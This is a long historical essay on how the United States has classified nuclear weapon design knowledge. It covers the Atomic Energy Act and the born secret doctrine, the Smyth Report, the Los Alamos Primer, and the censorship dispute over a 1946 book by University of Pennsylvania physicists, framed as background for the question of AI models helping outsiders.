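# Public Knowledge of Nuclear Weapon Design and the Nth Country Experiment

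## What weapon design knowledge is and how American law makes it secret

Nuclear weapon design is the physics and engineering of turning fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) into an explosive. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in the Manhattan Project, the Army's secret programme during the Second World War, and has kept their design under a unique secrecy law since 1946. Much of the physics has been public for nearly as long. The government released some of it deliberately and some by mistake, and people with no access to secrets worked out more on their own. The Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967 was the most direct test of how far such people could get. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. (The "Nth country" was whichever state might acquire the bomb next.) Governments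 and AI companies now ask a similar question about people helped by a language model.

### What a weapon programme needs

A nuclear weapon programme needs fissile material, a design, the ability to build what the design describes (trained people, workshops and ways to check the work), and a means of delivery, such as an aircraft or a missile. Success with one does little for the others. A country can have excellent physicists and no material, or a working device too heavy for any aircraft it owns. Secrecy about design hinders the designer and, to some degree, the builder. It does not directly restrict access to plutonium or missiles, which governments try to control with inspections, guarded storage and export licences.

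Fissile material is usually the hardest of the four to get, because it has to be made on an industrial scale. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. The useful isotope, uranium-235, is almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their very small difference in mass. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a programme has to breed it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes take years, specialised equipment and a great deal of money, and both are hard to hide from inspectors and intelligence agencies. The Manhattan Project spent most of its budget on the production sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and only a small share at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Stealing or buying fissile material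 would avoid the need to produce it, which is why guarding existing stocks matters so much.

Fission weapons get their energy from splitting heavy nuclei, and there are two basic types. A gun-type weapon, like the uranium bomb used against Hiroshima, fires one piece of fissile material into another. An implosion weapon, like the plutonium bomb used against Nagasaki, uses conventional explosives to compress its fissile material. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Far more remains secret about thermonuclear weapons than about fission weapons.

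### Kinds of design knowledge

People who argue over whether bomb design is "public" often mean different kinds of knowledge. General physics covers how a nucleus splits, why a chain reaction grows or dies out, and how the relevant elements behave. Universities teach it, and the nuclear power industry could not run without it. A credible design is a paper design that weapon experts, who know how real weapons perform, judge would work if somebody built it. To produce one, a designer has to choose an approach and correctly calculate how it would behave. Engineering drawings give the exact specifications and tolerances that a workshop needs to make each part. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts and never fully convey in writing, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal or an experimenter's sense that an instrument reading must be wrong.

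A physicist who says that the bomb has no secrets left is usually talking about general physics. An official who objects to a publication tends to be worried about a design. An engineer who doubts that either is enough to build a bomb is thinking of the drawings and the workshop. In many disputes over nuclear secrecy, each side has been right about a different kind of knowledge.

American classification rules follow roughly the same gradations. The current regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, give officials presumptions to start from. Officials presume that basic science, the properties of uranium and plutonium under ordinary conditions, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open. They presume that "detailed designs, specifications, and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives", including retired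 models, and the critical details of production processes are classified. An outsider's credible design is harder to place under these rules because it goes well beyond basic science but need not describe any weapon the United States has built.

Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot put into words, fits the classification scheme least well, because classification restricts what people can write down or say. Such skill stays out of publications even if no one classifies it. It spreads when the people who have it travel, so a government that wants to contain it has to pay attention to hiring, visits and training. A government can also lose the skill when those people retire.

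### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Scientists began keeping fission research secret before the government asked them to. The physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, started urging colleagues in February 1939 to withhold their results on uranium, according to *Security Classification of Information* by the classification specialist Arvin Quist. The first attempts failed, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. By June 1940, before the United States entered the war, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing fission papers before publication and limiting the sensitive ones to a small group of readers. The Army then imposed far stricter rules in the Manhattan Project. Quist notes that all information on atomic energy was already "born classified" there.

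After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of a bill, from December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found the line between the two too hard to draw. By Quist's account, they also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and news in early 1946 of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada hardened their view. In April, a Senate committee added a secrecy provision that *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data, calls draconian. The bill became law on August 1.

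The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in circulation that same spring, took a different approach. A State Department committee had drawn it up as a basis for international control of atomic energy, and it relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy. President Truman and his more hawkish advisers were unenthusiastic about it, but it leaked, the State Department published it, and people took it for the American position. The report's reasoning was sound, because material is much harder to get than a design. But its approach depended on an international agreement that never came, while Congress could enact secrecy alone.

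The new law created a category called Restricted Data, which Congress defined as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Information that fits this definition is automatically Restricted Data unless the government has expressly declassified it. No official has to examine a document, judge it dangerous and stamp it before it becomes secret.

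Under what lawyers call the born secret doctrine, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, contrast Restricted Data with ordinary classified information, which is "born in the open" and becomes secret only when the government acts to classify it. A diplomat's report of a conversation, for example, is not classified until someone with the authority classifies it. But on a literal reading of the Act, a physicist who works out a new weapon principle at home has produced a secret and may not be free to publish it.

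Congress went this far because, in Quist's summary, it concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable. The doctrine rests on the assumption that a new discovery in the field might be important enough to need control at once, before any official could review it. As a result, the category includes a great deal of harmless material, which stays secret until somebody acts to declassify it. Information also does not automatically lose its classification when a rival learns it. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) that even the idea of implosion stayed classified until 1951, well after the Soviet Union had shown that it had mastered the technique.

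During the war, according to Wellerstein, officials had assumed that nuclear secrecy covered only what government employees produced. The Act was vague about whether "all data" included the work of private citizens, but many people at the time thought it did, and the penalties for mishandling Restricted Data included death. Courts have had few chances to settle the question since, though Zhang and Henderson argue that the doctrine may apply even to the output of AI models.

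### The Act of 1954 and Formerly Restricted Data

Congress rewrote the law in 1954, and that year's definition of Restricted Data is still in force. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, though the word "design" was not in the 1946 definition. Like the earlier one, it also covers the making of fissionable material, which the 1954 law calls special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy.

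The 1954 text also gives officials two competing instructions. Under the heading *Control of Information*, the U.S. Code bars exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations, outside certain authorised agreements, until effective international safeguards exist. The next paragraph says that the spread of scientific and technical information on atomic energy "should be permitted and encouraged". To reconcile the two, officials must continuously review Restricted Data and declassify whatever they find can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". These powers first belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, and now belong to the Department of Energy.

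The 1954 Act added a second category, called Formerly Restricted Data. Some nuclear information, such as where weapons are deployed, is more useful to soldiers than to designers, and the armed forces wanted to handle it under their normal procedures. The Act therefore lets the Departments of Energy and Defense jointly remove such information from Restricted Data if they agree that it relates primarily to the military use of weapons and that ordinary safeguards can protect it. The category's name is misleading, because the information is still classified. According to the Department of Energy's definition of *Formerly Restricted Data*, it also remains subject to the same limits on transmission to other countries as Restricted Data.

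| | Restricted Data | Formerly Restricted Data | Ordinary classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Atomic Energy Act | Executive order of the president |
| How it becomes secret | It falls within the definition | Energy and Defense jointly move it out of Restricted Data | An authorised official decides to classify it |
| How it becomes public | Energy declassifies it, jointly with Defense if it mainly concerns military use | Energy and Defense jointly declassify it | A set date or event arrives, or an official declassifies it earlier |
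| Automatic declassification | Never | Never | Yes, unless an official exempts it |

### How the rules work today

In practice the doctrine is less strict than its name suggests. Officials treat new information that fits the definition as Restricted Data until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the director to weigh the harm of releasing the information as well as its subject. The director considers whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist group develop a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from its release. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify it.

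The rules are even stricter for private work. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that someone in the United States has generated without a government contract. Neither can delegate the decision, which must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register without giving details. These rules are hard to reconcile with the pure form of the doctrine. Quist writes that the government has no power to determine that something is Restricted Data, only the power to declassify it. But under these rules an official decides whether a private citizen's work is Restricted Data, which looks more like ordinary classification.

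The law also distinguishes public information from declassified information. Under the same regulations, an unauthorised disclosure does not by itself declassify anything, although a sufficiently credible one may lead officials to consider declassification. People with access to secrets must not confirm, correct or expand on what they see in the open literature, because their comments would show readers which parts are accurate. A true statement about weapon design can therefore be in a library for decades and still be legally secret, and nobody who knows it is true may say so. This silence is an obstacle for outsiders because the library also holds false statements that are not marked as false.

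In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a deregulatory rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), under which these regulations would have expired after five years unless the department extended them. *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments. A companion proposal left open the possibility of trying again. Expiry would have removed the procedures and the safeguards against overuse, but not the definition of Restricted Data, which only Congress can change because it is in the statute.

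### Prevention, delay and cost

The system dates from a time when, in the words of the *Classification Policy Study*, the United States was seeking to maintain "first a monopoly" in nuclear energy. That monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Even before the law existed, people disagreed about how much design secrecy could achieve. Wellerstein reports that the former Manhattan Project scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept". They held that Soviet physicists were just as able as American ones to discover the facts of nature, so secrecy could at best slow a rival slightly, and it would do serious harm to American science.

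The wartime record gives their opponents some support. One of the papers that American scientists withheld in 1940 showed that graphite would work very well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American result. That may be so, but a more careful measurement would have corrected the mistake without American help. The episode also concerns the production of material, where a mistake can waste years of construction, while an error in a paper design may take only some weeks of recalculation to fix.

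Secrecy about design could prevent a weapon, if building one requires an idea that competent outsiders would not find for themselves. It could delay a weapon, if they would find the idea only after false starts. Or it could just add work, by forcing a programme to hire more people and run more experiments before it could trust its own answers. The effect need not be the same for everyone, since a state with hundreds of physicists may lose a few months to a secret that a group of five never gets past. The cases that follow, from the official history of 1945 to the language models of today, are evidence of which effects secrecy has had and on whom.

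## The Smyth Report and the Los Alamos Primer

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department released a technical history of the Manhattan Project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of the physics department at Princeton University, wrote it, and it soon became known as the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, writes that he knows of no other secret weapon whose makers published a concise history of it within days of its first use.

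Smyth meant to call the report "Atomic Bombs", with a long bureaucratic subtitle. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, feared that the short title would leak, so he ordered his staff to add it with a rubber stamp just before distribution. In the rush of August 1945 hardly anyone used the stamp, and the subtitle became the title. In a recollection later published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, Smyth called it "somewhat embarrassing" that people named the report after him. While writing it, he had not known whether any author's name would appear.

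### Who wanted it, and why

The idea dates from early 1944, when the project's leaders began to worry about the period between the first use of the bomb and the laws and treaties that would eventually govern it. They drafted legislation and plans for international control. For what they called "Publicity", they arranged presidential press releases and hired William Laurence of the *New York Times* to write articles that other newspapers could copy. The most ambitious part of the plan was an official history. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, civilian scientists at the top of the project, wanted one, and Smyth, then working part-time on reactor design in Chicago, had suggested something similar. Groves commissioned him in April 1944. Smyth wrote the text in a Princeton office with barred windows and an armed guard next door.

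Smyth and Groves gave different reasons for publishing the *Smyth Report*. In his preface, Smyth (1945) argued that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide wisely "only if they are informed". He wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain the bomb's potential to everyone else, because he did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics. In his foreword, Groves wrote that the book contained all the scientific information the government could safely release. He warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

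About half a million people had worked on the project, and Groves expected that if he told them to say nothing at all after the war, the secrets would come out through many small leaks. With a published book, he could tell them that they were free to discuss anything in it and should treat everything else as secret. Wellerstein traces this approach to Hanford, where Groves had tried to ban all local press coverage and found that reporters who got no information from the Army dug up a good deal themselves. Groves also pressed Smyth to include more names, because he thought scientists who felt cheated of credit might reveal secrets while claiming it. Smyth later remarked that "two lines of reasoning quite opposite in the abstract" had led to the same decision.

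Because the bomb was an Allied project, the Americans also needed British consent. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists working on it, at first could not see why anyone would publish such a report, and reading the manuscript alarmed him further. Groves and Conant persuaded him that a report might be necessary "to maintain security of the really essential facts of the project". President Truman made the final decision on August 9. By Bush's account, Truman heard the arguments, said "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this", and ordered the release.

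For a few months, Truman allowed nothing to be released beyond what was in the Smyth Report, and Groves waited for Congress to legislate. When Groves saw that this would take time, he convened a committee of scientists in November 1945 to design a proper declassification system. According to Physics World, Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021) explores what might have happened if nuclear secrecy had instead ended with the first bombings.

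### The rules for what went in

Smyth first planned to write without regard to secrecy and let others cut the draft afterwards. To guide the cutting, he, Groves and the physicist Richard Tolman, who advised Groves, agreed on criteria in the spring of 1945. Wellerstein calls these the first declassification rules for the bomb. A fact could go in only if it mattered for a reasonable understanding of the project or had real scientific interest for American researchers. It also had to meet at least one of four further conditions:

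- competent scientists generally knew it already;
- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the news that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- about fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last condition required Groves and his advisers to predict what outsiders could find out for themselves, using only their own judgement. The Nth Country Experiment tested a similar prediction two decades later. The drafters were cautious about such predictions, and as late as July 31 they tightened one phrase to require that scientists "surely" would deduce a fact, not just that they could.

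Groves applied another argument to the chemistry and metallurgy. Smyth told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that Groves wanted most of this work left out because the average scientist could not do it without supplies that he had no way to get. Smyth admitted that he was not entirely clear how to apply this argument. It makes sense if Groves had in mind foreign governments, which could get the supplies and would save time by having the results, rather than average scientists, who seem to pose no danger if they cannot do the work.

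### What it disclosed and what it withheld

The result was a fairly full account of some subjects and almost nothing on others.

| Subject | What readers got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Fission, chain reactions and the reasoning that led to the project | Nearly all the numerical constants in the draft on Los Alamos |
| Making fissile material | Which methods the project used, and their basic principles | How engineers made the plants work; almost all plutonium chemistry |
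| The bomb itself | The general problem, and a vague mention of the gun method | Implosion, and the rest of the work on ordnance |
| Organisation | Sites, leading people and administrative history | Criticism of the choice of site for Los Alamos |

Censorship affected the chapter on Los Alamos most. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, recounts that Oppenheimer disliked the draft and sent back a long list of corrections, almost all to passages the censors removed anyway. The published chapter covers little after April 1943, when the laboratory had barely opened. Hanford, which used about a fifth of the project's resources, gets two paragraphs.

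An untrained reader could easily miss how much the Smyth Report left out. The chapter on one enrichment method, for example, covers the basic principles and calculations and looks thorough, but Smyth did not mark his omissions. A physicist would learn why the method should work but almost nothing about the practical difficulties of a plant that uses it. The book contained general physics and a history of the project, but nothing close to a credible design.

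The report's selection of material also gave the public a lasting impression that physicists had built the bomb. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz attributes this partly to security, because basic physics was the safest material to release, and partly to Smyth's own idea of what science was interesting. Wellerstein thinks that readers of her work have underestimated the second cause. In August 1944 the physics divisions of Los Alamos had only about 20 percent of its staff, slightly less than chemistry and much less than engineering and ordnance. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. The distortion affects arguments about secrecy, because people who think of the bomb as a feat of physics tend to conclude that publishing the physics revealed how to build it.

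### The argument over the roadmap

The most serious contemporary objection concerned the general direction the report gave other countries more than its technical detail. Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, complained that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". The Manhattan Project had pursued several ways of making fissile material at once because nobody knew which would succeed. A country starting in 1946 could read which ones had worked and avoid some of the cost of finding out. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security", and in 1952 Dwight Eisenhower complained that it had given away the exact locations of the production plants.

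Groves believed that the broad outline would come out in any case, because a foreign government could piece it together from newspaper accounts. He therefore concentrated on protecting the details. His critics thought he should have protected the outline, because anyone who knew it would find the details along the way. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, called the Smyth Report invaluable to any country starting atomic work, since nothing helps a large research effort more than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought the Americans had been wise to publish it, because total silence would have made the public eager for information and led to worse leaks.

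### Readers at home and in the Soviet Union

Editors at McGraw-Hill found the manuscript dull and suggested a rewrite, which would have sent Smyth back to the censors. He went to Princeton University Press instead and refused royalties. The book reached shops in September 1945, stayed on the *New York Times* bestseller list from October to January, and sold almost 127,000 copies before it went out of print in 1973. At Oak Ridge, where most workers had never known what they were making, the employees' welfare organisation sold 8,000. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used it as the starting point for their own book.

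The Soviet government had typeset a Russian translation of the Smyth Report by mid-November 1945 and published about 30,000 copies at the end of January. They went to scientists and engineers across the Soviet atomic project, and some reached people outside it. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalls that he had the book for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow inmates in a Moscow prison. He had forgotten or never understood parts of it, but one of his listeners, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, could fill in some of the gaps. Timofeev-Ressovsky had spent the previous year in prison and knew nothing of the atomic bomb, but he was an expert on radiation.

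The Russian translation includes a sentence that the Americans had deleted. In the August edition, Smyth explained that fission products can interfere with a reactor's chain reaction, an effect called poisoning, and added that an unforeseen case of it had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and the Princeton edition kept the explanation of poisoning but omitted the sentence about Hanford. The Russian translators gave the Princeton edition as their main source, yet the sentence appears in their text word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail and that the information "most certainly has been compromised".

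The sentence was indeed cut, and the translators clearly had both editions. But the deletion may not have drawn their attention to it, since they may have started from the August text and kept the sentence when they compared the two. The censorship was also incomplete, because the British edition of 1945 and a US government reprint of 1947 both contain the sentence. The sentence attributed the trouble to poisoning but omitted which fission product was responsible and how the engineers solved the problem.

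A wartime episode is better evidence that silence can reveal a secret. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and that nobody had responded to a paper of his. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. The historian Ethan Pollock retells the story in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*.

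### What the Soviet programme gained

The effect of the Smyth Report is hard to isolate because the Soviet Union also had its own expertise and information from spies. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the standard history *Stalin and the Bomb*, stresses that the country built a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s. Its physicists were publishing on nuclear chain reactions by 1939. In 1941, a spy passed Moscow a secret British study that judged a bomb feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Smyth Report did not contain. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

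Sam Schweber and Wellerstein, in the symposium, credit the Smyth Report with showing the Soviets the scope and general direction of a successful programme. The report was useful even though the Soviets had spies. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that some of the stolen information was a trap, and separate teams worked to check it. Pollock points out that stolen material became valuable only once experts had combined it with open sources, and an official American history was an obvious choice. Only Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, saw all the intelligence, but any engineer on the project could read the report in Russian.

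None of this is enough to estimate how many months or years the report saved the Soviet bomb programme. Barton Bernstein, another contributor to Schweber and colleagues, writes that how much it sped up the work "still seems rather unclear", because so much of the programme remains secret.

The known delays, though, suggest a limit to how much any book could have helped. Kurchatov first aimed for 1947, and trouble with plutonium production helped to push the date back to 1949. The plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium, and Kurchatov reckoned that a hidden stock found in Germany saved a year on his first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the project in some way, about half of them in mining and prospecting. The Smyth Report also had little influence on the decision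 to build the bomb at full speed. Stalin made that decision two weeks after Hiroshima, and Holloway attributes it to the shock of the bombing. The report probably saved the Soviets some false starts and some checking, but their largest problems were supply and construction.

### The Los Alamos Primer

The censors kept almost all the work of Los Alamos out of Smyth's book, and the laboratory's own introduction to bomb design stayed classified for another twenty years. In April 1943 Robert Serber, a young theorist who had worked closely with Oppenheimer, gave five lectures to 30 to 50 newly arrived staff. The physicist Edward Condon took notes and turned them into a 24-page document. The laboratory printed 36 copies, numbered the document as its first technical report, and introduced it to later arrivals as the *Los Alamos Primer*, the name still used today.

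Serber later explained that the newcomers needed the lectures because security rules at their separate universities had confined each group to its own part of the work, and most had "no idea of the whole story". They had to learn what the bomb was supposed to be, what theorists understood so far, and "why they needed the various experimental numbers". The *Primer* is therefore closer to a research agenda than to a manual. Serber set out the physics of a fission explosion, made rough estimates, sketched some possible approaches and identified what the laboratory still had to measure.

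The *Primer* was a guide to what physicists needed to find out, not a blueprint. It was useful to them because they could do that research. They could recognise which of Serber's estimates were shaky, and they had laboratories, machine shops and a government that would supply almost anything they asked for. Even so, more than two years passed between the lectures and the first test. Part of that time was spent waiting for fissile material, so it does not measure the difficulty of design alone. But in 1944 the laboratory had to reorganise itself around implosion, a side issue in the lectures. By April 1945 the numbers in the *Primer* were long out of date, and Oppenheimer, while correcting Smyth's draft, noted on one technical point that "we are not sure that the theories are right".

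The government fully declassified the *Primer* in 1965. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and none of them could learn anything from its wartime estimates. It remained obscure until 1992, when the University of California Press published it with Serber's annotations and an introduction by the historian Richard Rhodes. Several reviewers welcomed the book. Paul Henriksen valued seeing a participant go back and explain his work, including the mistakes, and John Ahearne thought young scientists could learn from how Serber used rough approximations to make sense of complicated events.

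Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had known Serber and Oppenheimer, wished that the *Primer* had stayed in obscurity "for another century or two". In his review in *Science*, he conceded that it held nothing technically useful to a Soviet bomb designer in 1950 or an Iraqi one in 1990. But he worried that its charm conveyed "a powerful message that bomb designing is fun" and might draw clever young people into weapons work as an adventure. That may be a fair criticism of how people remember Los Alamos, but it applies equally to memoirs and novels that contain no physics, and classification was never meant to address that kind of influence.

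## The Pennsylvania physicists' book of 1946

The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission but included almost nothing about bomb design. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, tried to see how much of the rest they could work out. By early 1946 they had written a book. One chapter mentioned the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, implosion, which censors had kept out of the Smyth Report entirely. The government had no procedure for handling a secret that outsiders had apparently found on their own, and it argued with the scientists for two years.

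### Nine outsiders

William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group. The title page of *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy* (1948) lists him as editor, with Bernard Goodman, Knut Krieger, Margaret Lewis, Walter Meyerhof, Park Miller, Simon Pasternack, Bernard Serin and Robert Vought. Five of the nine taught at the university and four were graduate students, the youngest aged 22. They had worked on radar during the war, so they had no legal duty to keep quiet about the bomb.

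Each of them gave seminars on part of the subject. Krieger, a chemist, covered plutonium chemistry, and Lewis, who had trained as an astronomer, covered the elements heavier than uranium. Pasternack lectured on reactors and Miller on the physics of the explosion. None was an expert in these topics, and the exercise would have proved little if they had been. They read what physicists had published on fission before the war, including the 1939 theory of Niels Bohr and John Wheeler. They started from the Smyth Report and went beyond it where they thought they could.

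The physicists agreed with the former Manhattan Project scientists who argued that there was no secret to keep, and they meant the book to demonstrate this. Gaylord Harnwell, who chaired the physics department, wrote in the introduction that it contained nothing a physicist of any nationality "could not already know" after reworking Smyth's report and the recent literature. He hoped that the restrictions on nuclear research would be temporary.

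Harnwell was right about most of the book, which was general physics. It is harder to judge whether he was right about the bomb. The physicists admitted that some of their estimates depended on measurements they did not have, and a textbook chapter that names an approach falls far short of a credible design. No one who knew how real weapons worked could tell them how close they had come.

### The manuscript reaches the censors

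McGraw-Hill, which had wanted Smyth's text rewritten, sent the manuscript to two outside readers, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The physicists responded by holding a press conference in April 1946 to oppose scientific censorship. Miller told reporters that if the Army objected to any sections, "we believe they are exceeding their authority".

No government censor had yet seen the book, and probably none had power over it. The wartime Office of Censorship had relied on voluntary cooperation and had since closed. The Espionage Act bound people who had worked on the bomb, but apparently not private citizens who speculated about it, and Congress had not yet passed the Atomic Energy Act. The physicists could probably have published without penalty, but they agreed to send the War Department a copy and asked it to confirm its stated position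 that no restriction covered summaries of published information with basic scientific comments. Officials treated this as a submission for review.

Groves's office passed the manuscript to the Manhattan Project's new Declassification Office at Oak Ridge. According to Quist, the office had begun work only that April, under Lieutenant Colonel W. S. Hutchinson, and its procedures were not due to take effect until the end of May. The office was set up to release papers by the project's own scientists. The director of the relevant laboratory and an expert reviewer each checked a paper against a secret guide, and Hutchinson's office made the final decision. The Pennsylvania book was the first manuscript it had considered from outside the project.

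The principles behind the guide came from the committee of scientists that Groves had convened in November 1945. The committee's reasons for releasing a fact included that people could readily obtain it "by theory or minor experimentation". It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" but decided against it. The Pennsylvania chapter was some evidence that people could readily obtain at least the bare idea of implosion by such means. But the committee also required officials to consider military security, and the guide kept implosion secret. Even the word was taboo inside the project. In Wellerstein's account, no official proposed releasing the idea on the grounds that outsiders had reached it.

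### Bradbury's advice and the censor's dilemma

The Declassification Office sent the most troublesome chapters to Los Alamos. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, read them with John Manley, the main reviewer for weapon design. Both men saw that chapter 11 broke the rules in their guides, but that telling the authors so would create a security problem of its own. In a teletype to Oak Ridge on May 23, Bradbury wrote that the government could ask the authors to leave out the whole subject of how a bomb is assembled, but that they "could hardly be asked to delete more specifically without loss of security".

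An official objection confirms a guess. Suppose an outsider has thought of several ways to solve a problem but does not know which of them works. If officials who do know ask him to delete only one, they have told him which to pursue. He could otherwise have learned this only through long calculation or experiment. Asking him to delete more reveals less, but it removes harmless material and still shows him which subject is sensitive. If he publishes anyway, readers who learn of the objection have reason to take the passage seriously.

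| What officials could do | What the authors would learn | What would happen to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the text | That officials see no reason to stop it | It appears in print with official approval |
| Ask for one passage to go | Which guess is probably right | It stays out of print if they agree |
| Ask for a whole subject to go | Which subject is sensitive | It stays out of print if they agree |
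| Decline to comment | Nothing, if officials always decline | It appears in print as one speculation among many |

Bradbury predicted that the situation would "frequently arise" and urged the War Department to "neither give sanction nor denial" to such publications. He advised it to state only that the manuscript involved no project work. He accepted that the idea of implosion would appear in print, but readers would have had no way to know whether it was correct.

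In July Manley became one of four senior reviewers who advised on declassification policy. In August the four wrote to Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country. The Pennsylvania physicists had held a press conference to say much the same thing.

### Groves's terms

Officials were unwilling to let the manuscript be published unchanged, so they proposed a compromise, which Groves accepted. The War Department would use Bradbury's neutral wording and neither approve nor disapprove of publication. But since the authors had submitted the text, it would also tell them that there were national security objections and might recommend deletions, which Bradbury had warned against.

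Hutchinson went to Philadelphia twice in July to see Stephens and Miller, and accused the physicists of having had access to secret reports. He asked how else they could have known the project's plutonium production rate, or the word "implosion". By asking about the word, he showed them that it mattered, if they did not already know. Stephens answered that the production rate came from Bohr, as quoted in the *New York Times*, and that implosion was a "common technical term" that anyone could find in a college dictionary.

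Stephens and Miller agreed to rewrite the section, which satisfied Hutchinson, but Groves insisted that it be removed entirely. Hutchinson explained that implosion was an idea the War Department wanted potential enemies to "work out for themselves" and not find in American publications. The authors would get a letter clearing the book if they dropped the section, but their publisher would get one objecting to it if they refused.

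Groves was arguing for delay, since he did not claim that foreign physicists would never think of implosion. The deletion came too late to delay the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs had already passed on his description of the plutonium bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission learned of his spying only in February 1950. The deletion might still have delayed some other country, but a country with physicists able to use the idea probably also had physicists able to think of it.

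The nine authors agreed to the cut on the condition that Groves himself write that "no suspicion attaches to the authors and their colleagues" over the material in the book. The War Department's public relations division sent a letter approving publication, but Groves waited until October and then declined to write the statement, saying he knew too little about the matter to express an opinion. "After all," he added, "I did not make or circulate any imputations."

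### The Atomic Energy Commission inherits the case

In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over. Restricted Data under the new law might include private work, so the commission had to consider whether chapter 11 had become illegal to publish. That July, with the book still in dispute, the Attorney General advised the commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work. He conceded that the wording left room for doubt and suggested an amendment, which Congress did not act on.

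William Parsons, who had run ordnance engineering at Los Alamos and armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, reopened the dispute by accident. He visited the University of Pennsylvania for its Founder's Day and had "a few highballs" with some younger physicists, who told him proudly about their colleagues' book and the blow it would deal to the idea of protecting bomb secrets. Parsons found an early draft of chapter 11 in the project's files. Neither he nor, apparently, the commission knew that the authors had agreed to cut the section on implosion. He warned a security officer that the matter was "loaded with dynamite", and he feared that the commissioners could be liable if they let the chapter appear.

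Parsons doubted that the physicists had reached their conclusions unaided. He thought that clever outsiders could mix with former Los Alamos staff, try out ideas in conversation, and judge from the reactions which were correct. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". The censor's dilemma also applies to private conversation, because a friend's change of subject can reveal as much as an official letter.

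Parsons offered no proof. Wellerstein, who worked from the commission's files, writes that the nine authors did not know they had described the type of design used at Nagasaki, which counts against the idea that insiders had confirmed it for them. But nobody had kept them apart from people who knew the answer, so the book is weaker evidence of what outsiders can deduce than an experiment that controlled whom its participants talked to.

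Two commissioners handled the case. William Waymack was aghast at the manuscript and stuck a note of protest into the offending section. He wanted the commission to have a general policy on secrecy with more moral force than its "mere caution, whim, or indecision." Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos who had served on the committee that wrote the declassification principles, was more sympathetic to the authors. Stephens explained to him that the section on implosion was already gone.

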